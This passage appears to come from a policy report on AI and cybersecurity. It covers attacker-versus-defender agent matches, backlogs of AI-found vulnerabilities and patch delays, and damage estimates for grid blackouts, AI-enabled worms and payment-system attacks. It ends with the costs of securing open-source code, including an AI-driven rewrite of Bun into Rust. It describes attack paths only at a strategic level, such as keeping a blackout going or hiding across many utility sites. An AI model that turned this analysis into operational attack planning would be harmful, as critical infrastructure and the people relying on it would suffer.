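Defenders succeeded much more often than attackers when patching one flaw counted as success. A gap that large would appear only about 2% of the time if the two rates were really equal. When defenders also had to keep their services running, the attackers' rate was slightly higher, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. It remained insignificant when defenders had to keep out every intruder as well.

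There were too few matches to show that the two sides are evenly matched. On the measure that includes running services, the results are compatible with anything from a 14-point lead for defence to a 22-point lead for attack. The conditions also helped defenders in some ways. Defenders had an administrator's password for their own computer, while attackers had only the opponent's network address, and 15 minutes was too short for longer attacks. People sometimes had to step in to guide the agents. The lead authors work for the company that makes the tool they tested. Claude Sonnet 4 is also far weaker than the models of late 2026.

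For an infrastructure operator, knowing how defenders damaged their own systems is probably more useful than knowing how they compared with attackers. Of the 25 entries that patched a flaw, 14 failed to keep everything running. Balassone and colleagues found that defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw. Lost uptime decided eight of the 11 matches that had a winner, and stolen data decided the other three. A hospital or grid company that let such an agent make changes freely might cause an outage.

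DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested AI's ability to repair software with no attacker working against it in its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software. DARPA reported that in the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or about 80%. That is good evidence that AI can write many of the patches that software makers need. But the competition didn't require anyone to install the patches on running equipment, where a faulty patch could stop a service.

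### What Project Glasswing found, and what got fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within the first month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and together they had found more than 10,000. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

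Anthropic did publish figures for a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the people who maintain the software, who had patched 75, or about 14%. For flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance reports that 97 of 1,596 had been patched, or 6%.

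Both percentages were bound to be low after so short a time. Software makers conventionally have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, and most of that period remained. Maintainers also sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic also acknowledged a bottleneck: people still have to confirm each flaw, report it, and design and test a patch. Many maintainers are volunteers who were already receiving many poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

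More than five months later, the public record of fixes had barely improved. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by 2 November Anthropic's list for open-source software had grown to 37,966 findings, with only 217 marked as fixed. That 0.6% is not a fair repair rate, because Anthropic (2026) defines the larger number as every possible flaw that Claude has suggested, before anyone checks it. Many may be wrong, and maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The list also probably misses some repairs, since VulnCheck's own search found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed.

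VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has better grounds for doubting Anthropic's accuracy. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings its reviewers check are real, but it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. One project's results can't be generalized to more than 1,000 projects, but they help explain why maintainers find the reports a burden.

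The partners' results look much better. In October Anthropic said its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports more than 9,300 patches released so far, in an account that also covers about 5,500 flaws Anthropic found itself. The 7% ratio of patches to vulnerabilities is not a reliable measure of the share of flaws fixed, because the data came from only 33 organisations, which sorted their findings in different ways, and a single patch can fix several flaws. The figures do show that companies repairing their own products can release thousands of patches, while volunteers have released hundreds.

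So far, VulnCheck knows of attacks exploiting only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that Glasswing found. This could mean that most were not very useful to attackers, as VulnCheck suspects, or that publishing them together with a patch prevented attacks. Either explanation fits Tal Be'ery's observation that break-ins have not increased as fast as the number of discovered flaws.

### How a backlog grows

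The bottleneck can be put as a simple sum:

Next month's unpatched flaws = this month's unpatched flaws + flaws found − flaws fixed

If a maintainer has 100 known unpatched flaws, learns of 20 more each month and fixes 20, the backlog stays at 100. If AI then raises discoveries to 100 a month and helps the maintainer double fixes to 40, the backlog grows by 60 a month and reaches 460 after half a year.

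The number of open findings on Anthropic's open-source list, meaning those not marked as fixed, withdrawn or duplicate, grew from 25,704 on 8 September to 35,660 on 2 November. Anthropic added 11,813 findings in that time and closed 1,857, of which 1,668 were duplicates, 174 were withdrawn and only 15 were marked as fixed. Most of the open findings were unchecked suggestions, so the number of real flaws waiting for a patch is smaller.

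The flaws were in the software before Claude found them, so a longer list does not by itself make anyone less safe. The danger is that someone else will find them too. The number of duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in those eight weeks, although some of the jump may reflect a change in how Anthropic keeps its records. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw. A maintainer who finds it will fix it, but if an attacker finds it before it is fixed, Claude's earlier discovery has protected nobody.

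### The wait between a patch and its installation

Once a patch is public, attackers can use it to work out the flaw and exploit systems that operators haven't yet patched. An operator that takes 60 days to install a patch is exposed for 30 days if attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, and for 59 days if they need only one. The table does the same calculation for three hypothetical operators.

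| Operator | Days to install | Days exposed if an exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if an exploit takes one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website with automatic updates | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Office network | 14 | 0 | 13 |
| Industrial plant | 60 | 30 | 59 |

In this example, an office that installed patches within two weeks used to be ahead of most attackers, but it no longer is when a tool like exploit_agent can turn a patch into an attack almost immediately.

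More frequent patches leave slow operators more exposed. If a supplier releases ten security patches a month and a plant takes two months to install each one, about 20 published flaws are open at the plant at any time. If the supplier uses AI to release 40 a month and the plant works no faster, the number rises to about 80. The plant will find it hard to catch up because it has to test patches and shut down equipment to install them.

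Delays also build up before the patch reaches the operator. In mid-October 2026 the Linux developers fixed a serious kernel flaw, found by Anthropic, that an attacker could exploit without logging in. Hackaday reports that on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux to companies, were still preparing their own versions of the fix, and that someone already seemed to be scanning the internet for vulnerable servers. Red Hat published firewall rules to block the attack in the meantime. An equipment maker that builds Linux into a controller had to wait for a fix before it could begin its own testing.

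Finding software flaws faster lowers an operator's risk when attackers would soon have found the flaws anyway and the operator can install the patch before they exploit them. But if attackers would otherwise have missed a flaw, finding it raises the risk when the patch reveals it to them long before the operator can act. A few years ago, this was probably true of many flaws in obscure industrial software, because few people had the time to look for them. As capable models spread, fewer flaws will stay hidden for that reason, so leaving them undiscovered becomes riskier even for slow operators. These operators would benefit most if suppliers found and fixed more flaws before selling the product, since those repairs don't have to be installed at a running plant.

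### Who gains and who loses

Large software and cloud companies are in the best position. They can use the newest models to find flaws in their own code, and they can often install the fixes for their customers. They come closest to Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage, though they could still fall behind if attackers got a better model first or if their engineers could not fix flaws as fast as they were found.

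Volunteer-run software projects gain much less, because they learn of more flaws but don't have enough people to deal with them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software. For now, paying for maintainers' time would probably do more good than paying to find more flaws.

Banks and other well-staffed operators can gain more from AI than attackers do if they know what software they run and can patch it within days. Besides finding software flaws, AI can help them stop fraud. One bank in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account. These operators' weak points are likely to be old systems written in-house, suppliers who patch slowly, and staff whom an attacker can trick.

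Small companies, hospitals and local authorities with few security staff will probably be worse off for the next few years, because they face more attacks and have less time to respond to each. Those that rely on a competent cloud provider will share some of its advantage without using AI themselves, as long as they protect their passwords.

AI makes it easier to break into water, power and other industrial systems, but does little to shorten the wait for a maintenance shutdown, when operators can install patches. An intruder still has to understand the plant well enough to cause lasting harm. Operators can make such harm more difficult to cause without waiting for a patch, by changing default passwords, separating the control network from the office network and keeping staff who can run the equipment by hand. AI could therefore help attackers more than defenders with break-ins and still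 leave attackers unable to cut off a utility's customers for more than a few hours.

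## How much damage could a major attack do?

A major cyberattack could plausibly do $100 billion of damage, about ten times as much as NotPetya, the worst so far. A program that spreads by itself is probably more likely to do that much damage than an attack on the power grid, which would need many separate break-ins to succeed at once. The probability of either is so poorly known that reasonable estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

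Estimates of damage also count different things. *Who Pays?*, a CSIS article by Surnow, distinguishes losses to single companies from losses to whole economies. The 2017 breach cost Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, up to $700 million in settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements, though the improvements were useful. A theft like the one at Binance mostly moves money to a new owner, while a blackout stops people from producing things, so $6 billion of lost output harms an economy more than a $6 billion theft.

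### A $100 billion attack on the grid

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), by Matthew van der Merwe of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, estimates what it would take for an attack to cause $100 billion in damage. About 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week. That makes 700 million person-days without electricity, at about $143 each.

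The estimate of $143 per person per day looks reasonable. The US economy produces roughly $250 per person per day, so it implies that a blackout stops a little over half of output. Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack* reports an estimate by the security company Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group that an attack on 100,000 customers would cost nearly $39 million a day, or $390 per customer. A customer is a household or a business, so if each represents two or three people, the daily cost is $130 to $195 per person. The real daily cost would vary over the week, because food keeps for the first few hours, but after some days emergency generators run out of fuel and water pumps stop.

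It is much harder to believe in 700 million person-days. Verdict puts the number of people who lost power in Ukraine in December 2015 at more than 230,000, and TechCentral gives the length of the outage as six hours. That is at most about 57,500 person-days. GovAI's scenario is about 12,000 times larger, which is what it means by four orders of magnitude, each order being a factor of ten. (Some accounts count 230,000 homes instead of people, which would reduce the ratio to perhaps 5,000.)

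### Two ways to keep the power off

GovAI considers two ways to cause such a blackout. In one, the attackers physically damage equipment the grid can't run without. Manufacturers build large transformers and generators to order, which takes months, so utilities have few spares. But separate protective devices normally disconnect a machine before it is damaged. In a 2007 US government test, testers wrecked a generator through its controls after turning off its protection. The attackers who cut power to part of Kyiv in 2016 also tried to disable protective relays, but failed.

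The other way is to trigger a cascading blackout, in which the loss of some lines or power stations overloads others until much of the grid shuts down. Protective devices spread the blackout by disconnecting equipment, but they also prevent damage to it, and engineers can usually restart the grid within about a day. To keep the power off for a week, the attackers would therefore have to keep disrupting the restart. By then everyone would know about the attack, and staff could operate many breakers by hand, as they did in Ukraine.

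GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck on either path. The main limit seems to be the operational capacity to combine different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. Each company has its own networks and equipment, and the attackers would have to stay hidden in all of them until the day of the attack. If they needed 100 sites and the staff at each had an independent 2% chance of discovering them before then, the chance that all 100 intrusions stayed hidden would be only 13%. One discovery might ruin the plan if the operator warned the others and they found the same traces.

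Real attackers have some ways around this. Many sites share equipment and settings, which is partly why the attackers in Poland could cut contact with 30 wind and solar farms on the same day. Volt Typhoon kept access to some American operators for at least five years. AI agents could also take over some of the coordination. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents divided up the work without being told to, although they were attacking one company over the internet and didn't need to understand a substation. If coordination is the main limit, a test of how well a model writes exploits is a poor measure of how close it is to enabling this attack.

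### Why $10 billion may be a better threshold

Some AI developers set capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level, that trigger extra safeguards. A damage figure can help define a threshold, because the developer can ask whether its model would make an attack of that size possible. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that companies' current thresholds usually lack a specific account of how the harm would happen, and that governments' thresholds are vague.

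GovAI argues that a $100 billion grid attack would be a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed at that scenario. A model that let low-skilled attackers carry out such an attack would probably also pose more serious dangers in other fields. The strongest states may already be able to carry one out, so a better model might change little for them. Outside active conflict, they seem to hold back mainly because they fear retaliation or escalation, and AI doesn't obviously remove that fear.

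Attacks costing $10 billion look qualitatively easier, so GovAI thinks they may give more useful thresholds. At $143 per person-day, $10 billion corresponds to 70 million person-days, such as 10 million people without power for a week or 70 million for a day. To cause a one-day blackout, attackers don't need to do lasting damage to equipment or spend a week fighting efforts to restore power. An accidental blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some for up to four days, and official investigators put the American cost at $4 billion to $10 billion. Estimates for attacks on smaller regions fall in the same range. Batteries International reports $12 billion to $65 billion for an attack on Texas's grid batteries, although that estimate comes from a company that sells risk assessments to energy firms.

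The argument about thresholds concerns AI developers. A grid company also has to plan for wartime, when a hostile state might already expect retaliation and so have less reason to hold back. GovAI still considers the $100 billion scenario useful for understanding risks to infrastructure, including smaller risks.

### The trillion-dollar blackout

A much larger figure has circulated since the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge published *Business Blackout* (2015). In their scenario, malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and causes a blackout across 15 states and Washington, DC. Insurance Journal reports a cost of $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

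Lloyd's worked out three versions of the scenario. The blackout in the middle version is very close in size to GovAI's. The person-days in the table were calculated by assuming that power returns at a steady rate between the points Lloyd's gives, and they are counted only up to day 21.

| | GovAI | Lloyd’s, middle version |
|---|---|---|
| People without power | About 100 million | 93 million |
| Duration | About a week | Half restored within 3 days, 90% within 21 |
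| Person-days | 700 million | About 710 million |
| Cost | $100 billion | $130 billion direct; $544 billion with knock-on effects |

Lloyd's estimates direct losses of about $183 per person-day, close to GovAI's $143. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore comes from the $414 billion that Lloyd's adds for effects on the wider economy over the following five years. That addition is less certain because some lost output returns after a short shutdown, as factories work overtime and customers make purchases they had put off. Losses would approach $1 trillion only if the blackout were worse and the economy recovered slowly.

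Lloyd's assumes that attackers manage to damage 50 generators, while GovAI treats success at so many sites as the main obstacle. The Lloyd's appendix explains that a generator risks damage unless it matches the grid in voltage, frequency and three other respects. Lloyd's withheld the details of the attack method for security reasons, so outsiders can't check how feasible it is. Its scenario is therefore better evidence of what a long blackout would cost than of whether hackers could cause one.

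Insurers would cover less than a tenth of the total loss in either case. Insurance Journal puts their claims at $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion. In the extreme version, the largest share of claims, up to $25.4 billion, would come from businesses that lose income because a supplier has stopped operating, according to Global Reinsurance's *US power hack cost could top $1tn*.

### Damage that spreads by itself

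A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone directing it. Its makers only have to release it once, so they avoid most of the coordination that a grid attack needs. If the number of infected computers doubles every hour, one infection becomes about a million in 20 hours.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), another GovAI report, studies worms that encrypt, erase or corrupt data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion, and that modest changes to the code could have made either far worse. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch, which halted it after seven hours. NotPetya's makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, though it spread to other countries anyway. They think worst-case versions of the two worms could have caused damage on the order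 of $100 billion.

The hard part of making such a worm is writing an "elite exploit", one that spreads without any action by the user, lets the attacker run commands remotely with high privileges, and works against widely used software. The National Security Agency (NSA) developed the elite exploits behind WannaCry and NotPetya. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and both worms were using them within two months. From 1998 to 2005, when software was easier to break, lone hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. So plenty of people have been willing to release worms, and a model that could write elite exploits would remove the obstacle that now stops most of them.

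Halstead and Righetti estimate the risk by combining how many groups could release a worm, how willing they are to do so and how much damage it would do. In a hypothetical example, if ten groups can release a $10 billion worm and each has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one such worm that year is 40%. If AI raises the number of capable groups to 30, the chance rises to 79%. It doesn't triple along with the number of groups because more than one group may release a worm in the same year.

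The report also draws on a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. They considered a scenario in which open-weight AI models without safeguards enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The median estimate of the chance of a worm costing at least $10 billion in 2026 was roughly three times as high as in a scenario where AI stopped improving. Expected damage from all worms was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars a year. The risk model gives a smaller increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but it counts only the first major worm.

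These are rough figures. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and they had read a draft of the report, which may have pulled their answers towards its assumptions. They also disagreed widely about how willing states would be and how capable mid-level attackers are. Their agreement on the overall size of the risk is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because people can reach similar totals from quite different estimates of the factors behind them.

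The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti think both dates now look too late because Claude Mythos Preview is so much better at writing exploits. They don't consider the threshold met, because nobody had released a version of Mythos to the public without strong safeguards, but they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of the same quality would meet it. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, which would mean such a model arrives between August and November 2026.

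The PHP flaws of October 2026 had some features of an elite exploit, and attackers were using them days before the fix, but no major worm is known to have followed. Evidently, such a flaw doesn't lead to a worm that does $10 billion in damage unless someone wants to build one. Owners can also limit the damage by disconnecting their machines, though this disrupts their own operations.

The median respondent also thought that keeping models closed and adding safeguards would reduce the risk, as would giving vetted defenders a four-month head start before an open release. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough, and the slow repair of the flaws found by Project Glasswing supports this doubt, at least for software that volunteers maintain.

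### Banks and payments

Damage can spread through the financial system without a blackout or a worm, because banks rely on the payments they receive from each other during the day to fund the payments they send. If a large bank can receive payments but not send them, money piles up there and other banks run short. In 2020, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York modelled what would happen if any one of the five most active US banks could not send payments, and found that it would affect 38% of the network on average.

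A bank that doesn't know who will be hit next has good reason to hold on to its cash, which leaves other banks even shorter of cash. When the New York economists added this hoarding to their model, the value of missed payments reached more than 2.5 times a day's US output. The economic loss would be smaller, since banks could make most of the payments later and a central bank can lend to those that run short. Lending helps less if the attackers have corrupted the records of who owns what, because customers who can't tell which records are sound might withdraw money even from healthy banks.

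Banks that never deal with each other may also use the same software or cloud provider. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, with no attacker involved. Allianz Commercial (2026), an insurer, cites an estimate that this cost the 500 largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance covered $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion. An attacker who controlled such an update could also try to destroy data, and that damage would take much longer to repair than a crash.

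The largest estimate in this field is $3.5 trillion in lost global output over five years. It comes from another Lloyd's scenario, which Allianz Commercial also cites, of an attack on a major payments system. The loss is well under 1% of what the world economy would produce in that time, though the countries and companies hit first would suffer far more than the average. Like the $544 billion estimate for the blackout, this figure depends heavily on how long the knock-on effects last.

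Actual losses have been much smaller, but the worst ones are growing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. The Fund warned that attacks on financial institutions could threaten financial stability.

### How likely is any of this?

Most of the figures above are estimates of how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is. A 1% yearly chance of losing $100 billion and a 10% yearly chance of losing $10 billion both average $1 billion a year, but they call for different preparations, because an organisation that could absorb the smaller loss might not survive the larger one.

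The best-known recent probability comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater. Attar and Habib (2026), in *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, wrote on 13 November that the fund was managing money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of "an economically destabilizing attack" within the next year. They point to several trends:

- The number of zero-days that attackers exploit has roughly doubled since the first open models with real hacking skill came out.
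- The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days.
- Bridgewater's own database shows steep growth in cyber incidents and in the share of them attributed to AI.

These are reasons to expect more attacks, but there are no past cases from which to estimate how many would be serious enough to destabilise an economy. "Destabilizing" could also mean anything from a bad week on the stock market to a recession. And a fund may sensibly protect itself against a risk it considers less likely than one in three if protection is cheap compared with the possible loss. The number is better read as a sign of how worried some professional investors are than as a measured probability.

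Even the trends are hard to measure. Surnow puts the time from a vulnerability's disclosure to a working attack at 2.3 years in 2018 and 1.5 days in 2026, while Attar and Habib's average is 11 days. Both show a steep fall, but an operator deciding how fast to patch would draw different conclusions from 1.5 days than from 11.

The historical record puts only very wide limits on the yearly chance of a major attack. From 2010 to 2025, one attack, NotPetya, cost about $10 billion, and none cost $100 billion. If the yearly risk was constant over those 16 years, the 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 30% for a $10 billion attack and zero to about 17% for a $100 billion attack. The risk has surely changed, though, since attackers had no capable AI agents for nearly all of that time.

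Lloyd's gave its blackout scenario a "benchmark return period" of 1 in 200, or a 0.5% chance each year (Fortune, 2015). European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a once-in-200-years loss, so the figure is at least partly a planning standard. The figure also predates NotPetya and AI agents.

Cyber conflict veterans disagree about what to expect. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Mandiant founder Kevin Mandia predicts an attack on a few specific targets or one industry, because it would make no sense for attackers to use up their best tools on everything at once. Former CIA director Michael Hayden was more certain than the others Axios interviewed that an attack on an unprecedented scale is coming. Mandia's reasoning applies better to states, which choose when to use their tools, than to a worm, whose makers may not control where it spreads.

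McDonnell's *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026. The attacks on utilities that summer did little harm. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that hackers affected water pressure in some towns, where officials advised people to boil their water as a precaution, and that an attack on a British power plant had no effect on the wider supply. This is mildly reassuring about what attackers can do to pumps and turbines today, but it is almost no evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Even if a $10 billion attack had a 10% chance of happening each year, nine years out of ten would pass without one.

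## What would it cost to fix shared software?

Fixing the open-source software that infrastructure depends on most would probably cost between $100 million and a few billion dollars. AI has made the programming much cheaper, so most of the money would go to people who check the changes and help others adopt them. The total depends mainly on how much software counts as important.

### Why so few pay for code that everyone uses

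Open-source software is code that anyone can read, use and change. Most of it is free, so companies build it into their products instead of writing the same functions again. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *Develop a Digital Technology Fund to secure and sustain open source software* cites estimates that 95% of software relies on open source and that about 75% of the code is open source. A single flaw can therefore reach thousands of products, including some whose makers don't know who wrote the code.

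Shared software may have very few maintainers. *The Great Refactor*, a 2025 essay by Bradley and Sastry for the Washington think tank IFP, notes that the encryption library behind Heartbleed had five core developers in 2014, when the flaw exposed at least half a million servers. The essay puts the cost of the clean-up at $500 million or more. Dnsmasq, a networking program in most versions of Linux and many home routers, had one main maintainer when several serious flaws became public in 2017.

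Suppose 10,000 companies use a library, and a $200,000 security review would save each of them $100. The total savings would be $1 million, five times the cost, but no company will spend $200,000 to save itself $100. Each would rather wait for another to pay. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, lose almost nothing when someone exploits a flaw in their code. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) points out that attackers do have an incentive to find flaws, because a criminal who extorts a ransom keeps the money.

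Large companies pay to secure some of the projects they rely on. Aas (2026), whose non-profit promotes safer programming languages, guesses that projects with enough money and motivation could use AI to remove as much as 95% of their existing flaws by the end of 2026. He expects the vast majority of other projects to become extremely vulnerable. If he is right, public money would do the most good at projects that no large company pays to secure.

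### Three estimates of three different jobs

Bradley and Sastry want to rewrite 100 million lines of important code in a safer language for $100 million. Operation Patchlight would spend $2.4 billion on fixing open-source flaws and on tools for infrastructure operators. *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?* (Niplav, 2025) gives the widest range. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible, and estimates the cost of having AI fix most vulnerabilities in open-source software, which others had proposed as a defence against AI takeover.

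| | The Great Refactor | Operation Patchlight | Niplav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 100 million lines in widely used libraries | The most critical open-source projects, plus tools for operators | All security-relevant open-source software |
| Method | Adds up salaries and other costs | Proposes a budget that can grow or shrink | Simulates a total from uncertain inputs |
| Cost | $100 million over five years | $2.4 billion over three years, plus donated AI | Median $1.9 billion; 5% to 95% range $31 million to $168 billion |
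| Human labour | Included | Included | Left out |

Only Niplav tries to estimate the full cost of fixing shared software. Bradley and Sastry price a fixed amount of work at $1 per line of code. IFP based its figure for Patchlight on how much money it judged would attract good people and new companies to the problem, so the figure's closeness to Niplav's median is a coincidence.

Patchlight's budget is $2.4 billion. IFP would put $1.4 billion into finding and fixing flaws, starting with $100 million in the rest of 2025 and rising to $300 million in 2026 and $1 billion in 2027. The other $1 billion would fund grants to companies and non-profits building AI tools for operators, such as an assistant that helps a hospital's only system administrator install patches. IFP also wants AI companies to supply at least $1 billion worth of free or discounted AI each year for five years. This would cost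 the companies much less than $5 billion, because they charge more for AI than it costs them to run.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered slots. A program written in C or C++ can try to read or change almost any slot, and the programmer has to make sure it uses only its own. If the program reads past the end of its data, it may expose passwords or encryption keys, as happened with Heartbleed. If it writes past the end, an attacker may be able to take control of the machine. Using memory after the program has released it can cause similar problems.

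Memory-safe languages prevent these errors. Python and Java do so partly with checks while the program runs, which slows it down. Rust does most of the checking when the program is compiled and rejects code that fails, so it can replace C in software that has to be fast.

Bradley and Sastry cite estimates that memory errors account for about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. The share of break-ins that a rewrite would prevent is certainly lower, because the estimates cover only flaws in code written in those two languages. The 2021 Log4j flaw, which let attackers into systems around the world, was in a Java library and did not involve a memory error.

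The share of Android vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76% to 24% over six years. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages such as Rust, while leaving most of the old code alone. This is good evidence for using Rust in new code, but weaker evidence for rewriting old code on a large scale.

About $70 million of the Great Refactor's budget would pay 43 staff. Another $10 million would go to maintainers, $5 million to outside security testing and $5 million to AI. Fifteen Rust engineers would check the translations. To cover 100 million lines in five years, each would have to check about 6,000 lines every working day. That is far more than anyone can read carefully, so automated tests would have to catch most of the mistakes.

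Bradley and Sastry expect the project to save $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, at an average cost of $4.8 million per incident, and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. Removing a flaw in advance would then save $24,000 in expected damage and $3,000 in repairs, or about $27,000 in total. To save $2 billion, the rewrite would have to remove about 74,000 memory flaws, or one in every 1,350 lines. Patching that many individually would cost $222 million, more than twice the price of the rewrite. Nobody knows the true number of flaws, and the savings also depend on people switching to the rewritten libraries.

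Developers can remove some kinds of flaws in bulk without rewriting a program in a new language. In *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, describes an old program of a few hundred thousand lines in which every database query was open to attack. His team wrote one safe function for queries, switched every query to it and banned any other method. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and kept them from coming back. Gaynor says this kind of fix would suit six of the ten leading causes of exploited flaws in 2025. Such a fix would usually be worth trying before a rewrite.

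### Bun: half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which like C leaves memory management to the programmer, and he grew tired of fixing the resulting crashes. In May 2026 he had Claude translate it into Rust. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that translating the 535,496 lines took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of tokens, or 31 cents a line. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. At the Great Refactor's pay rates, their work would have cost about $840,000.

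Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the reasoning behind it. Once all the files were in Rust, Claude fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then repaired the program until it passed every test on six types of computer. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and correcting the instructions.

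At 31 cents a line, 100 million lines would take $31 million in tokens, six times what Bradley and Sastry budgeted. That would raise their total to about $124 million, or $1.24 a line, so the plan could still be workable even if its AI costs were badly underestimated. Speed wouldn't be an obstacle either, since the work equals 187 projects of Bun's size and would take a little over 100 days with 20 running at a time.

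But Bun was an unusually easy case. Its tests make more than a million checks and work whatever language Bun is written in. Bradley and Sastry want to choose libraries with enough tests to validate a translation, which may rule out some of the most neglected ones. Sumner also knew the code and could decide for himself to adopt the new version. An outsider would have to persuade maintainers, who may not know Rust, to take responsibility for code they didn't write.

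Sumner was mainly trying to stop crashes, not keep out attackers. Passing the old tests shows that a program behaves as it did before, which may include the same security flaws. The $165,000 does not cover the 11 rounds of AI security review his team carried out after adopting the Rust version. Rust's usual guarantees do not fully apply to about 4% of the new code, and Bun still relies on large components in C and C++.

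The port also introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Testing missed one because it appeared only in the version built for users, not in the one built for testing. In another case, Claude had copied an old mistake that could make the original program write past the end of a list, but the Rust version shut down instead. Shutting down is much better than letting an attacker in, but an unexpected shutdown can also be a serious problem in a power station's control system.

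Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used one of the company's models before its release. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, provided some outside confirmation that the result works when he found the Rust version inside Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on millions of devices.

### Rebuilding the $1.9 billion estimate

Niplav's range runs from $31 million to $168 billion, a factor of about 5,400. Niplav adjusted a model that an AI had generated, and the essay gives its results but explains few of its inputs. A simpler calculation with three inputs gives almost the same answer:

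Cost = lines of code × tokens per line × price per token

The ranges below are illustrative and are not Niplav's. They were chosen to reach Niplav's total, so the match doesn't make either calculation more likely to be right.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low | Spread of the total with this input fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 100 million | 100 billion | 1,000 | 170 |
| Tokens per line | 20,000 | 2 million | 100 | 1,450 |
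| Price per million tokens | $1 | $10 | 10 | 4,000 |

The geometric midpoints of the inputs are 3.2 billion lines, 200,000 tokens per line and $3.16 per million tokens, which give a total cost of $2 billion. If the inputs vary independently, the 5% to 95% range runs from $27 million to about $150 billion, a factor of about 5,500. This is much smaller than the full spread of 1 million (1,000 × 100 × 10) because all three inputs are unlikely to be very low or very high together.

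Here the amount of code is the main cause of the spread. Holding it constant would shrink the spread from a factor of 5,500 to 170, while holding the price constant would shrink it only to 4,000. Different input ranges would change how much each input contributes, but price wouldn't be the main cause under any reasonable ranges. The lowest price Niplav quotes is $0.15 per million tokens, for text sent to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) lists $25 per million tokens for text generated by Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the price ranged between those two figures, the other inputs would still have to vary by a factor of about 1,000 to produce Niplav's range.

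Niplav's mean, about $140 billion, is more than 70 times the median because a few simulations produced enormous costs. The mean would be a poor guide for a budget because a government doesn't have to commit to the most expensive case. It can start with the most important software and stop when further work no longer seems worthwhile.

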